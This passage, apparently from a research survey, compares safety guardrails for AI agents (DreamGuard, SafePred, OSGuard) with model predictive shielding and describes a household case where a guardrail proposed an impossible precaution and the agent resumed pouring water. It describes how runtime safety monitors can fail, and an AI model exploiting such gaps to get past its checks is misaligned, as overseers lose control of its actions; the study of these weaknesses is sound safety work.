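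Unlike model predictive shielding, the guardrails do not check in advance that a safe alternative exists. DreamGuard only interrupts the agent. SafePred and the *OSGuard* guardrail ask the agent for another proposal, so any replacement has to come from the planner. In one household task that Zhao and colleagues examined, an agent was about to pour water when its guardrail suggested a precaution. The precaution turned out to be impossible, and the agent went back to pouring.
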